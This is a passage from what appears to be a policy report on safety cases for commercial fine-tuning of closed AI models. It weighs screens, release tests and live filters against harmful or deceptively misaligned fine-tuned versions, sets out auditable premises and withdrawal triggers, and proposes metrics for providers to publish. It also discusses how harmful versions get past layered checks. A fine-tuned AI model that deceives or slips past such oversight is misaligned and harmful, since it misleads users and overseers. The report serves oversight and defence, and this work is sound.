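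B should not use its list of approved customers as evidence about deception or sabotage in the older model's fine-tuned versions. If there are only 20 versions, B can examine each one and report what it found, along with the prompts and behaviours it tested. If there are too many to examine, B should limit its alignment claim to the base model and tell customers that the claim does not cover their fine-tuned versions.

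How much Developer C's layers support together depends almost entirely on their shared blind spot. Suppose that C runs 10,000 jobs a year and ten are harmful. With three independent layers that each miss 10%, the chance that C stops all ten is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. With the 5% blind spot, it is about 60%. Using the earlier figures for the weapon claim (0.99 confidence if no harmful version gets through, 0.5 if one does), C's overall confidence is 0.985 with independent layers and 0.79 with the blind spot. So C would be as safe as A if its layers were independent, but not if they had a 5% overlap, which C hasn't measured.

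Claims about mass harm are harder still to support. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million a year. C would expect one harmful version to get past its layers every two years on average. For C to stay under the limit, each of those versions would need to have less than a one-in-five-million chance of leading to such an event.

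C may therefore claim that its restrictions reduce misuse, and by how much if it has measured the layers together. The restrictions don't justify claiming that nobody can get weapon instructions. A live filter that customers can't turn off would help more than another screen. If it raised confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 in the cases where a harmful version got through, overall confidence would rise from 0.79 to 0.91. If the filter were good enough to justify release on its own, C could make the stronger claim, but the argument would then depend on the filter and no longer need the fine-tuning restrictions.

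On alignment, C may make claims only about the versions and behaviours it has tested. For example, it could claim that every version in use, tested with the customer's own system prompt, deceived no more often than the base model on 400 test items. It may not claim that fine-tuned versions of its model don't deceive people. Until C has sampled its customers' models and measured how often they go wrong, it should leave untested fine-tuned versions out of its alignment case and make sure whoever approves the product knows this.

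### A premise that an auditor can check

"Customers cannot fine-tune the model" is too vague for an auditor to check. It doesn't specify which model, who counts as a customer, or when. Developer A could write this instead:

> From 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, nobody outside the developer can start a training job on Model X (the 3 November 2026 version), or on any model made from it, through the developer's own service, cloud companies P and Q, or any custom, preview or research programme. No version trained by an outsider is in use. The evaluators listed in the annex may train versions inside a controlled interface, and the developer deletes each one within 30 days.

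The premise has to name the exact version because developers sell several models under similar names and may replace one without changing its name. The phrase "any model made from it" covers specialised versions, such as one that refuses less often in security work.

Listing the channels matters because a restriction often covers only one of them. OpenAI's published timetable ends self-serve fine-tuning but doesn't mention the Custom Models programme. Microsoft lets customers request access to GPT-5 fine-tuning through its model catalogue. New channels can also open quietly. When Microsoft announced the private preview of Frontier Tuning in June, it was already working with companies such as EY, McKinsey and Bristol Myers Squibb (Microsoft, 2026).

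OpenAI and Microsoft retire fine-tuned models on different schedules, so a safety case that assumed the same schedule for both could be wrong by a year. Published dates can also be unclear. In its February announcement about GPT-4o, Microsoft promised existing customers that training would end "no earlier than" 31 September 2026, which gives only the earliest possible end and uses a date that doesn't exist. Some dates are easier to check because OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the list of models that programmers can request from its service, so an auditor could monitor them automatically.

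A developer that sells fine-tuning has to state its job conditions as well. C could write that every version of Model X in use meets these conditions:

- C trained it directly from the version of 3 November 2026, by supervised fine-tuning and within the limits in the annex.
- It passed release test 7, with the customer's own system prompt included.
- It answers users only through a live filter that the customer can't switch off.

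An auditor can check all of this in the logs. C would still need separate evidence that versions meeting the conditions behave acceptably, but that claim would be clearly distinct from the records.

The phrase "directly from" rules out repeated fine-tuning, which some monitoring methods handle badly, but this restriction takes work to enforce. Microsoft lets a customer copy a fine-tuned checkpoint to another region or subscription within the same organisation, then train it further and deploy it there. Deleting the original doesn't affect the copy, so a provider that withdraws a harmful model also has to find its copies and any models the customer trained from them.

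The developer should also list the events that withdraw the premise. For A, any of these should do so:

- A seller, preview or custom programme offers to train Model X or a model made from it.
- A cloud company's contract changes, or a seller postpones the date on which training ends.
- Someone steals the weights, or the developer has good reason to suspect it.
- An outsider's version turns up in use, including one that an evaluator should have deleted.
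- The developer changes the weights behind the name Model X.
- The period ends and nobody has renewed the premise.

C needs a longer list of events that would lead it to withdraw its premise, because the premise depends on procedures that can fail. C should withdraw it if the screen, the release test or the filter changes or stops running, if C adds a training method such as reinforcement fine-tuning, or if a published attack gets past all of C's layers on C's own model. It should also withdraw the premise if a version in use turns out to be harmful, or if there are more versions than its evidence covers.

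If A withdraws the premise, the safety case no longer shows that the product is safe, although the product isn't necessarily dangerous. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe allows itself a month to correct such problems, in an extreme case by restricting access. A can act faster if a cloud partner launches a tuning service by mistake. A can have the service switched off the same day, check the logs for completed jobs and restore the premise. If the weights are stolen, A can't undo the loss and would have to write a new case without the premise.

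### The case that the remaining risk is small

A provider might reply that fine-tuning is too small a product to justify this much concern, since relatively few customers fine-tune closed models and most of those have ordinary data. The provider might add that someone will notice if a customer's chatbot starts telling people to electrocute themselves.

Some evidence supports this. The only public usage figure is Microsoft's "hundreds of customers" for two fine-tuned models. All the emergently misaligned models described so far came from researchers' experiments rather than a customer's accident. Commercial services may also be safer than experiments on open models suggest. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports repeating some of its experiments on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, with five epochs of training on ordinary instruction data. The researchers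 took the results as an encouraging sign that OpenAI had built safety guardrails into the service, but said they could conclude little because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the training works.

Suppose a provider hosts 500 fine-tuned models, each handling 500 requests a day. One model in 1,000 has gone wrong by accident, and it gives a harmful answer once in 5,000 requests. The provider would then expect about 18 harmful answers a year among 91 million requests, or one in five million. Even if nobody noticed the faulty models, the original model's ordinary mistakes would probably do more harm.

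If the numbers are right, this is a good argument for a claim about total harm from accidents. It gives much weaker support to the claim that nobody can get weapon instructions, because a single attacker's model could provide them even if the other 499 models behaved well. The average can also understate the harm if the faulty model is widely used. If it handled a million requests daily, it would give 200 harmful answers a day.

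The point about conspicuous failures is the weakest part. A model that suggests electrocution to bored users is easy to notice, but a release test would also catch it, so customers' complaints mostly reveal failures that the provider's own tests would find. Both would miss the insurer's invented policy numbers. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that few models have gone wrong.

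Providers could settle much of this by publishing figures they already hold or could collect cheaply:

- how many fine-tuned models are in use for each base model, and what share of requests goes to the busiest ones
- how many jobs they run each year, how many each layer rejects, and how many known harmful jobs get past every layer in a joint test
- how often customers' models misbehave more than the base model, in a random sample tested for deception as well as dangerous content, with customers' own system prompts
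- how many customers have loosened or switched off the live filters
- how many models they have withdrawn for bad behaviour, how long each was in use, and whether a test, a complaint or chance revealed it

The accident rate matters most. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, a provider would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen models and find no failures. A provider with only 500 models in use could test them all and know the rate for that test without estimating it. Publishing these figures would not reveal a customer's identity or how to get past a particular screen, and a provider that considers them commercially sensitive could show them to an auditor instead.

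OpenAI could still do this for a service that has run for years, but its best opportunity ends when the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down in January 2027. After that, it could test any weights it had kept, but it would no longer see how the models behave with real customers on its service.
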